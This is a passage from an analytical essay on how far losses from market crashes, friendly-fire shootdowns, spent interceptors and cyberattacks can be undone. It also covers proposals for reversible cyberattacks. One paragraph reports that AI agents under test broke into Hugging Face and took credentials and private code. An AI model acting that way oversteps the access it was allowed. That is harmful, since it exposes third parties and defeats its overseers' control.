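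The fall lasted only a few minutes. But the trader had cancelled only the unsold part of the order, and the completed sales cost Citigroup $48 million. This was 3.4 percent of their value, close to the fall in the index, which suggests that the firm had sold too cheaply and that the sales stood. The buyers gained that $48 million. Other investors who sold in those minutes also sold too cheaply, and the $48 million does not include their losses. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The fines may make another such error less likely, but they did not compensate anyone who had sold at the low prices.

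### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Citigroup made the error in 2022 and bore much of the cost. In the cryptocurrency crash of 10 and 11 October 2025, the losses fell largely on people who had borrowed to trade. CoinGecko, a crypto data company, traces the start of the crash to President Trump's announcement of 100 percent tariffs on Chinese imports. By its count, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions, including $3.21 billion in one minute. Forced sales lowered prices further, which could trigger more forced sales. Nearly 1.7 million traders had positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, according to Brave New Coin's *Binance Announces Some User Compensation After $20 Billion Market Crash* (2025).

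The $19 billion is the total size of the closed positions, and the traders' own losses were smaller. A trader with $1,000 can borrow $9,000 and hold $10,000 of Bitcoin. If the price falls 10 percent, the trader loses the $1,000, the exchange closes the position, and the full $10,000 counts toward the total. Calculating the traders' combined loss requires knowing how much they had borrowed.

Some liquidations happened at prices that were plainly wrong. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, three tokens meant to track the value of another asset briefly traded well below it. One of them, USDe, is meant to stay at about a dollar. Suppose a trader has put up 1,000 USDe tokens as security and must keep that security worth at least $800. If the exchange values each token at 70 cents, the security falls to $700 and the trader loses the position, even if the token returns to a dollar within the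 hour.

The law firm Seward & Kissel notes in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that a valuation that could trigger liquidations came from a single source. It suggests that an index of prices from several exchanges might have changed the outcome. Binance also said that years-old orders had contributed to steep falls in some other tokens, much as stub quotes had on the stock market in 2010.

The crash hurt some traders who had bet correctly. In crypto futures, one trader's gain is another's loss. If the losers run out of money and the exchange's reserves cannot cover the gap, the exchange closes winning positions as well, a practice called auto-deleveraging. For example, a trader might own $10,000 of a token and hedge it with an equal bet on its fall. If the token drops 30 percent, the gain on the bet should offset the $3,000 loss. But if the exchange closes the bet after the first 10 percent, the bet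 pays only $1,000, and the full drop leaves the trader with a net loss of $2,000. The insights4vc newsletter *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* reports that many platforms used auto-deleveraging and that Binance used about $188 million to cover bad debts.

Binance compensated users but did not restore the positions they had held. It paid about $283 million to users of the three tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). A Binance representative told DL News that the exchange would not pay for "losses resulting from market fluctuations" or for unrealised profits. As criticism grew, Binance offered another $300 million to users who had suffered forced liquidations and $100 million in low-interest loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated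 in Selloff* (2025).

Deciding which losses to reverse would also have been hard. The three tokens had a clear reference value, but much of the wider fall followed real news about tariffs, so a lower price was not necessarily an error. Months later the industry still disagreed about what caused the cascade, and the head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed Binance's marketing.

### "Only money"

Grey and Segerie's remark that market crashes "only affect money" fits most of the trillion dollars that vanished and returned in 2010, but how much was recovered depends on whose loss one counts. The Dow had regained about 90% of its loss by the close, while someone who sold at half price in a trade that the exchange let stand recovered none of theirs.

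The buyer's gain makes up for this loss only if a dollar matters equally to the buyer and the seller. Moving $20,000 from someone's retirement savings to a trading firm's profits leaves total wealth unchanged but still does harm. People also need money at particular times, and a later payment may come too late to save a house purchase or a business. A comparison of flash crashes with wars should therefore include some lasting harm from the crashes too.

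## Why destroyed platforms and deaths cannot be undone

A share sold too cheaply in a crash still exists, so its new owner can in principle give it back, but an aircraft destroyed by a missile cannot be returned. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them. The US Navy could not undo the loss, but it investigated the mistake and spent millions of dollars on preventing another.

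### The shootdown by USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the carrier's fighters were returning to land when sailors on the Gettysburg, believing all friendly aircraft had landed, mistook an approaching F/A-18 Super Hornet for a Houthi cruise missile.

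Within about a minute the Gettysburg fired two anti-aircraft missiles at two Super Hornets. The crew of the first watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it exploded. The second crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), nobody died or suffered a major injury.

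Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly: an electronic identification system that queries approaching aircraft, and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The investigators still held the captain responsible and called his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available".

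Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain, the officer who could have stopped the engagement, gave no order to do so. In American air defence, an order to hold fire applies even to missiles in flight, which crews must keep from hitting their targets if they can. The missile's flight is therefore combat's closest equivalent to the day or more between a trade and its settlement, but at short range it lasts seconds.

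### Why nobody could cancel the shot

To cancel a trade, an exchange needs a shared record, known parties, a reference price, authority over both sides, an error that outsiders can recognise, and something the buyer can return undamaged. The Gettysburg shootdown met all the conditions except the last, because the aircraft was destroyed.

Ships and aircraft left enough of a record for investigators to reconstruct the engagement minute by minute, and nobody disputed who had fired or at whom. The equivalent of a reference price was also known, because just before the cruiser fired, the Navy had a working aircraft and two unhurt aviators. The Navy owned both the ship and the jet, so it could settle the matter without an outside authority. The error was obvious, since an American cruiser should not shoot at an American fighter. But the Navy could not put the aircraft back together. A US official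 told The War Zone, for its report *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, that the Navy had not recovered any of the three Super Hornets it lost on that deployment, two of them in accidents.

Almost no weapon that works by physical force meets this condition. Dykstra, Inglis and Walcott (2020), in *Differentiating Kinetic and Cyber Weapons to Improve Integrated Combat*, write that such weapons "almost always produce irreversible physical effects". They allow for exceptions such as rubber bullets, but most weapons are meant to do damage that is permanent or slow to repair.

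Between allies, the record of what happened and the authority to settle it are weaker. On the third day of the American war against Iran, in March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within minutes of an Iranian attack. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected instead. By May a report to Congress also named a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). The two governments agreed from the start that the shootdown was a mistake, but the public account of who was responsible changed.

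All six aviators shot down by mistake over Kuwait ejected and survived, but nobody could restore their three aircraft. One of the pilots was flying again about a month later, when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

Between enemies, most of the other conditions for undoing an error are missing too. Each side keeps its own record and hides much of it, and no authority can order either side to make amends. The error is also harder to recognise than a one-cent sale, because an accidental missile strike that sinks a warship does the same damage as a deliberate one. The victim has to work out the intention from other evidence, possibly while more missiles are on the way.

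### From repairable damage to a sunk ship

Some physical damage can be repaired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records that an Iranian strike lightly damaged eight American F-15s at a base in Jordan in September 2026, and that all eight returned to service. After the carrier Truman collided with a merchant ship in February 2025, workers in Greece cut away damaged parts of the hull and sealed the spaces behind them, and the ship returned to the Red Sea to fight. Full repairs will wait for an overhaul the Navy has already scheduled. For damage of this kind, the recoverable fraction, r, can be close to 1.

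The scale of damage can itself slow repair, because more and more buildings wait for the same builders, as Thomas Johansmeyer, who works in insurance, notes in *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks*, an opinion piece on the war in Ukraine. A shipyard that can repair one damaged destroyer in a year may need several years to repair five.

When a weapon destroys a machine outright, the owner can only buy another, which restores the military capability but not the money. Voiding a trade leaves neither party out of pocket, whereas a government that replaces a drone has paid for a second one. So r for a destroyed machine is 0 if the damage is the lost wealth, but it can rise towards 1 if the damage is the lost capability and a replacement arrives in time to matter.

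Drones are the simplest case. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that can watch an area for hours and fire missiles, costs about $30 million (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran up to early October 2026, including at least 45 Reapers. At that price, 45 Reapers are worth about $1.35 billion.

Crewed aircraft cost more to replace, and some have no exact replacement. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in apparent friendly fire, American military says* uses an Air Force figure to estimate the cost of the three F-15Es at nearly $40 million each in 2026 dollars. Replacing them would probably cost more, since the Air Force no longer buys the F-15E and the current model is more expensive. The US Congressional Budget Office put equipment losses up to 1 August at between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion, depending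 on how the military replaces what it lost.

Some aircraft are also scarce. An Iranian attack damaged an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft that tracks planes and missiles over a wide area. The Congressional Research Service describes such aircraft as ageing and limited in number, and warns that losing them could create gaps elsewhere. Boeing stopped building the E-3 decades ago, so the Air Force can cover a loss only by moving another one from somewhere else or waiting for a different aircraft.

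A sunk warship is even harder to replace. A new American destroyer costs more than $2 billion and takes several years to build, and its crew needs time to learn to work together. A damaged ship may survive even when many of its crew die. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, and Iraq said that the pilot had mistaken it for an Iranian ship. The Navy repaired the Stark and returned it to service, so r was high for the ship. It was 0 for the 37 sailors killed in the attack, although Iraq paid about $27 million for their deaths.

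### Replacements that arrive after the battle

An error can also use up weapons that a country needs later. If an automated air defence battery fires at false tracks, it may empty its launchers without hitting anyone. The war with Iran showed in unusual detail how long it takes to replace spent interceptors, although American and allied forces fired most of theirs at real missiles and drones.

| Interceptor | Used by the US military, according to officials cited in August 2026 | Recent production per year | Return to pre-war stock |
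|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 1,700 | about 650 of the latest type, half for other countries | three years or more |
| THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at high altitude | about 200 | 96 | end of 2029 |
| Standard Missile, fired from ships | about 150 | not given | early 2029 |

The numbers used come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). The production rates and dates come from *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. CSIS worked from the Pentagon's budget documents because the size of the stocks is secret.

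Most of the delay comes before the first missile leaves the factory. After Congress approves the money, officials need months to agree on a contract. The manufacturer must then order parts, some of which take a long time to make, and build the missiles. CSIS concludes that the problem is now time rather than money. For ship-launched interceptors in the 2027 budget, it expects 36 to 39 months between the funding and the first delivery.

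Small Wars Journal, citing CSIS estimates, puts the price of the latest Patriot interceptor at $3.9 million and the number used in the first 39 days at between 1,060 and 1,430. If the United States receives half of the 650 built each year, replacing them would take 3.3 to 4.4 years. A false alarm that used up 100 interceptors would cost $390 million, and replacing them would take nearly four months at the same rate.

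CSIS's restocking dates may be too optimistic. Mark Cancian, who co-wrote the CSIS estimate, told Task & Purpose (*It could take the US military 3 years to restock*) that the dates depended on Congress passing the next budget, and that heavier use would push them back. Strikes resumed after the April ceasefire. In September the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the military had probably used between half and two thirds of its stock of certain interceptors, and that replacing some types would take at least five years even with faster production. The Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", although President Trump said in September that the country had more munitions than it could think of using.

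Replacing wasted interceptors years later restores the stockpile but not the military position. The Heritage Foundation estimated that American and allied forces fired about 1,738 interceptors at 622 Iranian missiles in the first four days, or almost three for each (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Suppose a base has 120 interceptors and fires three at every incoming missile, so it can engage 40. One night it wastes 60 interceptors on a false alarm. The next day 40 real missiles arrive, and the base can engage only 20. Three years later a factory delivers 60 new interceptors. These replace the ones wasted on the false alarm, but they do not bring back whatever the other 20 missiles destroyed.

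If no attack had come in those three years, the delivery would have restored everything lost except the money. How much of the loss from spent weapons can be recovered therefore depends partly on the enemy, and an enemy who learns of a shortage has a reason to attack before it ends. CSIS calls this period a "window of vulnerability" and worries about a conflict in the western Pacific. The loss of the F-15Es over Kuwait created a similar problem. No production line could have replaced them within the 38 days that the first phase of major combat lasted, and the Air Force could send others only by taking them from units that might need them.

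A market rebound can come too late for an investor whose broker has already sold their holdings. In war, though, recovery may take years, and the loss of ground or a ship may decide what happens next.

### How far uncrewed systems help

If neither side's machines carried people, many mistakes would mean losing only money and time. American forces lost at least 45 Reaper drones in the war with Iran, and no crew died because the drones carry none. In February 2024 a German frigate mistakenly fired two missiles at an American Reaper over the Red Sea (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). Both missed. If one had hit, the United States would have lost a surveillance drone worth about $30 million, and governments may react more calmly to such a loss than to a death.

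Losing a crewed aircraft can also lead to further losses, because others go to search for survivors. After Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, American forces deliberately destroyed two MC-130J transport aircraft that had been supporting the search. They also destroyed four small helicopters during rescue operations. A drone's crew sits at a ground station and doesn't need rescuing, which is a good reason to expect uncrewed systems to raise r for some errors.

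The people who fire a weapon may be wrong about whether anyone is inside the target. The crew of the Gettysburg thought they were shooting at a cruise missile, which carries nobody. The Patriot battery that killed a Tornado crew in 2003 made the same kind of mistake. A rule that allowed a system more errors when it shoots at uncrewed targets would depend on the same identification that failed in both cases. That rule would be safe only if no friendly or civilian aircraft carrying people were present, or if the system could recognise them very reliably.

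Drones also attack places where people are. In January 2024 one killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported preliminary findings that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone returning to base. The soldiers died even though neither the attacking drone nor the one it may have been mistaken for had a crew. Losses could become purely material only where machines destroy other machines far from anyone. An autonomous weapon over a city, a port or a busy air route can still kill people by mistake.

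### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and put its air defences on alert for a counterattack. A few hours later Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. A unit of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 176 people aboard.

Iranian officials at first blamed a technical fault. Three days later Iran admitted that its forces had shot the aircraft down by mistake. Iran's civil aviation investigators said in their final report, in March 2021, that the unit had moved its launcher without correctly realigning it. The system therefore showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction, and the operator took it for a threat. He could not reach his command centre and fired without permission. A Canadian government team examined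 the case separately and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it blamed Iranian officials for recklessness, including leaving the airspace open.

By then the shootdown had been documented, admitted and explained, and the dispute turned to payment and blame. At the end of 2020 Iran's government had set aside $150,000 for each victim's family. In 2021 an Ontario court awarded C$107 million plus interest to relatives of six of the dead, in a case Iran did not defend, but a Canadian judge has little power to make Iran pay. An Iranian military court sentenced ten people in 2023 and gave the unit's commander the longest sentence. That July, three and a half years after the shootdown, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain, the countries of many of the victims, took Iran to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, to establish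 what Iran owed.

In 2010, an exchange needed only hours to decide which trades to cancel, and its decision also settled the losses. No step taken after flight 752 could reverse the deaths, although each helped the families in some way. They learned from the admission what had happened, and payments could support people who had lost a parent's income.

### Restitution and compensation in international law

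Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation must make full reparation. Lawyers usually work from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. These put restitution first, so the state must restore the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit.

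Compensation covers the damage that restitution has not made good, insofar as it can be valued in money. Where neither is enough, the responsible state owes what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. A state that wrongly seizes another's drone should return it and pay for any harm the delay caused, but if it has destroyed the drone, it can only pay. After flight 752, the four governments asked among other things for the return of the victims' missing belongings, which were among the few things Iran could still give back.

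Courts and negotiators put a value on the consequences of a death, such as lost income, funeral costs and the suffering of relatives, but the sums vary too much to measure the loss. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $225 million for harm to people in a war that had begun in 1998. The court could not establish how many people had died, and worked with a range of 10,000 to 15,000. Even if all the money had been for the deaths, it would have come to $15,000 to $22,500 per death, far less than Iran's offer to the families of flight 752. The amount depended heavily on what the Congo could prove two decades later.

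Some mistaken attacks lead to no legal claim. The articles apply only if a state broke an obligation, and an honest mistake in combat does not always break one. Allies may also agree in advance to waive claims against one another, as NATO members did for many service-related losses in their 1951 status of forces agreement. A government can also pay without accepting that it owes anything, as the United States did for Iran Air flight 655, which one of its cruisers shot down in 1988.

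## Which cyber damage can be reversed

On 23 December 2015, hackers shut down almost 60 electrical substations in Ukraine and left more than 230,000 people without power. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) reports that the outage lasted only several hours. The transformers and power lines were intact, so engineers could restore power by switching the substations back on by hand. If missiles had destroyed the transformers, repairs could have taken months.

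A cyberattack, an attack on computers or the machines they control, can therefore do damage that people later repair almost completely. Johansmeyer thinks such damage is typical of cyberattacks. He ranks attacks by how permanent their damage is, with nuclear weapons at the most permanent end. His example of a reversible attack is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down an American fuel pipeline for five days. He contrasts it with physical damage to Ukrainian wind farms, which were still out of action months later.

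The comparison somewhat favours cyberattacks, because the pipeline's attackers had damaged only computers. Johansmeyer also estimates that cyberattacks will account for less than 1 percent of insured losses from the war in Ukraine, which suggests that they did little damage but doesn't show that the damage could be reversed.

How much people can recover depends on what an attack does to its target. The table gives rough values of r, the recoverable fraction, for the target alone, based on judgement rather than measurement.

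| Damage | How people undo it | r for the target | What usually stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted service | stop the attack or restart the system | close to 1 | work missed during the outage |
| Encrypted data | use the key or a backup | close to 1 if either works | work missed during the outage |
| Wiped data with a backup | copy the data back | close to 1 | changes since the last backup |
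| Wiped data without a backup | re-create it from other records | low, often 0 | most of the data |
| Damaged machinery | repair or replace it | 0 for a destroyed machine, higher for the capability | money and time |
| Stolen information | make it useless to the thief, where possible | 0 for the secrecy | whatever the thief has already gained from it |
| Exposed attack tool | build another | 0 | secret access, and control over who uses the tool |
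| Lost trust | inspect the system and wait | varies | decisions made in doubt |

### Interrupted services

Some cyberattacks stop a system from working only while they last. In August 2008, as Russian forces invaded Georgia, attackers flooded Georgian websites with so much traffic that ordinary users could not get through. Healey (2024), in *Cyber Effects in Warfare*, cites a review that found reduced service on 35 percent of the country's networks. The National Bank of Georgia suspended all its electronic services for 11 days.

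According to *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010), the websites were fairly easy to repair once the attacks stopped. But the government could not tell citizens what to do during the attacks, and that advice was of little use after the fighting.

An interruption can also begin by mistake. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, allegedly to measure the size of the internet. Smeets explains that a bug in how it spread made computers too slow to use. The program did not destroy files, so administrators could get a machine working again by removing it. Like Knight Capital's faulty trading software in 2012, it caused harm its owner never intended, faster than people could respond.

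### Restored systems and lost time

Suppose people eventually restore all the data or equipment that an attack disabled. Let D be its value, c the loss for each day without it, and t the number of days. The recoverable fraction of the whole damage is then:

r = D / (D + ct)

If an attack encrypts records worth $20 million and stops work worth $3 million a day, r is 20/23, or 0.87, when the firm gets the decryption key after one day. It falls to 20/50, or 0.4, when the key arrives after ten days, although the firm recovers every record in both cases.

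The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 caused both reversible and irreversible damage. Criminals encrypted computers on the company's business network, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. It paid about $4.4 million for a key, but the decryption program was so slow that staff also relied on their own backups. The pipeline normally carried about 2.5 million barrels a day, nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, so the five-day shutdown delayed roughly 12.5 million barrels. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. Later deliveries refilled the tanks, but people who had missed a day's work could not recover it.

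The Justice Department recovered part of the ransom in June, worth about $2.3 million by then. The attackers had also copied company data, and neither the decryption key nor the recovered money could make that data private again.

In combat, the loss may come all at once instead of building up day by day. Healey recounts that in the late 1990s the American cruiser USS Yorktown stopped at sea after its software tried to divide by zero. A crew can recover from such a fault by restarting the system, but a ship that cannot move or defend itself during a missile attack may sink before the restart. Rowe gives the example of a hospital patient who can die if an attack delays the computer that runs a respirator. In such cases, r depends less on how well people repair the computer than on the harm done before they finish.

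### When the data is gone

On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya encrypted computers and displayed a ransom demand, but nobody had a key that would work, so paying was useless and the encryption had the same effect as wiping the data.

NotPetya disabled most of the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk, which was not the target. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. Employees handled much of the business by hand during that time, and he said volume fell by only 20 percent. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

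The rebuild depended partly on luck. Maersk kept many copies of the servers that controlled who could log in to its network, and these copies updated one another. This protects a company if one server breaks, but NotPetya could spread to the copies as well. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, only one survived, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Connected copies may all fail together, so a backup raises r only if the attack cannot reach it.

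The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, was easier to repair in principle. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers overwrote data in tens of thousands of the modems that connected customers to Viasat's network. The company said the modems were not permanently unusable, but by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors, since a modem that cannot connect may not be able to receive a repair over the network.

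The outage also reached Germany, where operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, so most of the service's value was preserved. Ukrainian forces used the network too, and Healey writes that their commanders switched to other means of communication. He credits Ukraine's preparation with defeating the attempt to disrupt its command. A fallback lowers c, the loss per day in the formula above, and this can matter as much as a quick repair.

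### Damaged machines

Stuxnet, which Healey describes as an American and Israeli operation, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Cleaning the computers could prevent further damage but could not repair broken centrifuges. Installing replacements restored Iran's capacity but did not recover the enrichment work it had missed.

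The sabotage also made Iranian engineers distrust machines that still worked. An American participant told the journalist David Sanger, whom Healey quotes, that after a few failures the Iranians shut down whole stands of 164 centrifuges and searched them for sabotage. They could restart a stand simply by deciding to, but they had to be confident enough to do it. The Iranians also reportedly fired staff.

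Protection that does not depend on the computer under attack can limit this kind of damage. A mechanical pressure-relief valve, for example, still opens when the control program gives false readings.

### Secrets, tools and trust

In 2007 Chinese hackers stole blueprints for the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft. The United States still had the blueprints but had lost their secrecy, so China could not have undone the damage by returning them. Healey writes that China went on to deploy a copy of the aircraft. Even if a thief deletes a stolen file, its owner cannot check that nobody made another copy or remembers what was in it.

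The owner of a stolen secret can sometimes make it useless by changing what it describes. In a military exercise in the mid-1990s, hackers playing the enemy took two hours to steal the other side's orders for the next day's air raids. Commanders who discover such a theft can write new orders, though this takes some work and causes some delay. A stolen aircraft design is harder to make useless, because nobody can redesign an aircraft overnight.

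In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI reported that they reached 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, as well as credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials, according to SecurityBrief UK, but neither step makes the copied code secret again.

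The leak of a secret attack tool cannot be undone. NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had developed. Hackers had published the tool that April. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many companies had not installed it. The agency could not recall the published copies, and each computer that received the fix made the tool less useful for spying.

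If an automated system uses a secret tool against the wrong target, the target may keep a copy and learn which flaw to fix. The attacker could then lose the use of the tool, even if it restores every file.

People can lose trust in a system even when it has no technical damage. In late 2022 a hacker aligned with Russia posted screenshots from Delta, the system that Ukrainian commanders use to share battlefield information. Healey thinks the hacker exaggerated his access, possibly to make commanders doubt the system. If they had stopped using Delta, they would have lost its benefits even though it still worked.

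After an intrusion, people may need longer to check a system than to repair it. Healey quotes the researcher Daniel Moore on the network that lets American operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Moore argues that if operators found an intruder, they would have to shut the network down while they investigated, because an altered command could send a missile towards friendly forces. They might reinstall the software within a day but not trust it for weeks.

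### Attacks designed to be undone

In the cases above, victims mostly had to repair the damage themselves. Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes four methods attackers could use to make cyberattacks easier to reverse. The methods differ in who can undo the damage.

If an attacker encrypts the victim's data and keeps the key, whoever holds the key can restore the data. The victim may also recover it from a backup, though this takes time and trained staff, and someone must first work out which files the attack changed.

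Another method scrambles data according to a recorded plan. If an attacker adds 13 to every number in a file and then swaps the file's two halves, anyone who knows the plan can swap them back and subtract 13. Without the plan, the victim might eventually work out the changes. But restoring only part of the system from a backup can make matters worse, because it may overwrite good data that the attacker moved.

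The attacker can also withhold information by intercepting messages, storing them and delivering them later. Only someone with the stored copies can return them. Rowe thinks late information is usually better than none, and it helps the victim trace what else went wrong. But an air-raid warning has little value after the raid.

The fourth method is deception, in which the attacker makes working equipment appear broken, for example with false error messages. To reverse the attack, the attacker only has to reveal the truth, and victims who discover the trick can recover without help. But Rowe warns that the victim may distrust computers for a long time afterwards.

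All four methods can fail. A victim may disconnect its computers from the internet, so the attacker can't reach them to make repairs. Its staff may load the wrong backups and leave programs that no longer work together. An attacker may also be slow to stop. Rowe suggests that if Georgia had surrendered midway through the 2008 campaign, the cyberattacks would probably have continued for some time, because the attackers had coordinated them mainly in advance.

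Whether encryption can be reversed also depends on the attacker's records. An automated system that encrypts a thousand computers needs to keep a usable key for each one. If it spreads to computers that its operators never meant to attack, they may not know where to send the keys. If they lose the keys, the encryption does the same damage as wiping the computers.

The victim must also let an enemy help repair its computers. Rowe proposes that attackers sign their code with a cryptographic mark, which identifies them and lets them prove afterwards that no marked code remains. They could not use it to prove that they had left no unmarked code. A cautious victim might accept the key, copy its data to new machines and discard the old ones, but this would make recovery slower and more expensive.

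A neutral third party could reduce this problem. Rowe proposes that a body such as the United Nations hold the decryption keys and assess the damage. If both sides had attacked, it could repair their systems in alternating stages, so neither gained a large advantage by recovering first. Hostile states would then be under something like the common authority that stock exchanges have over traders. But both sides would have to trust the third party and give it the correct keys.

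Attackers might use reversible methods for selfish reasons, such as owing less in reparations or encouraging the enemy to respond in kind. They may also have a legal reason. C4ISRNET reported in 2018 that Rowe and other military researchers expected irreversible cyberattacks might one day count as unjustified force where reversible ones were readily available. But Rowe acknowledges that reversibility leaves attackers with less to lose and may therefore encourage more attacks. If the reversible share of damage rises from 50 to 80 percent but the number of equally damaging attacks triples, the lasting damage grows by 20 percent.

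### Reversible attacks in a crisis

Max Smeets, a cybersecurity researcher then at Stanford University, argued that states could use reversible attacks much as they use economic sanctions. A state would disable something valuable, demand a concession and restore the system if its opponent agreed. By contrast, a government that bombs a power station can only offer not to bomb another. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, the abstract of a talk at CISAC, a Stanford research centre, adds that a reversible attack need not be public, so the opponent can give in without losing face.

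Smeets sets three conditions for an attack of this kind to work. It must hurt enough to matter, the opponent must know who is responsible, and the attacker must control how long the damage lasts. He admits that the first and last conditions conflict, because reversible damage confined to computers may be too small to influence a government, and larger damage that spreads to the physical world may be hard to reverse.

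The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut electricity to more than 230,000 people, but Ukrainian engineers restored it within hours, which would have left the attackers with little to bargain with. An attacker who wants to coerce a victim wants to be the only one who can undo the damage, but an attack made by mistake does less harm if the victim can undo it too.

American military doctrine suggests that effects a state can recall or end may carry less risk of retaliation. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Fischerkeller (2022) calls this presumption dangerous in a crisis. He and a colleague had argued in 2019 that reversible attacks could help rivals manage escalation in ordinary competition, but in a crisis, he says, war seems likely and each side is trying to judge how far the other will go.

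His argument draws on work on bargaining by the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. If two drivers are heading towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve, a driver who visibly cannot steer forces the other to choose between swerving and crashing. A state that makes a reversible attack and says so shows that it can still back down, and its opponent may take this as weakness and press on.

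The evidence on either side is thin. Fischerkeller cites war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games, players used offensive cyber operations only after attacking with conventional weapons, and many said they feared escalation. But they were wary of cyberattacks in general, so the games do not show how an opponent would react to a reversible one.

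Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano were more hopeful, claiming in 2019 that cyber options could help calm a crisis. They based this on a study of disputes between rival states and on simulations. Fischerkeller replies that none of the disputes in their data was a crisis in the usual sense. In the simulations, participants first said whether they wanted to escalate or calm the situation, then chose from options the researchers had already labelled. The results show what people chose when they wanted calm, but not whether their choice would have calmed the other side.

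Fischerkeller acknowledges that nobody has seen two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength use cyberattacks against each other in a military crisis, so his argument rests on deduction. It also assumes that the attacker has told the victim that the damage is reversible. Otherwise, the victim may see only thousands of disabled computers and respond as if the data were permanently lost.

Telling the victim that the damage can be reversed may not be enough, because the victim has reasons not to believe an attacker. NotPetya also came with a false offer to restore the data. The attacker could decrypt a few files, but that would not prove that the key worked on the rest. Smeets himself acknowledged, according to C4ISRNET, that victims may lose confidence in their systems and write them off as a sunk cost. A victim who expects nothing back has no reason to make a concession to get it.

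Fischerkeller's warning about appearing weak concerns a state that wants to look determined. But a state whose automated defence has encrypted another country's computers by mistake wants to look unwilling to escalate. Handing over a working key at once, without demands, supports its claim that the attack was an accident. This helps only if the victim trusts the key enough to try it and has not already struck back.

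## Whether a crisis can calm down after irreversible damage

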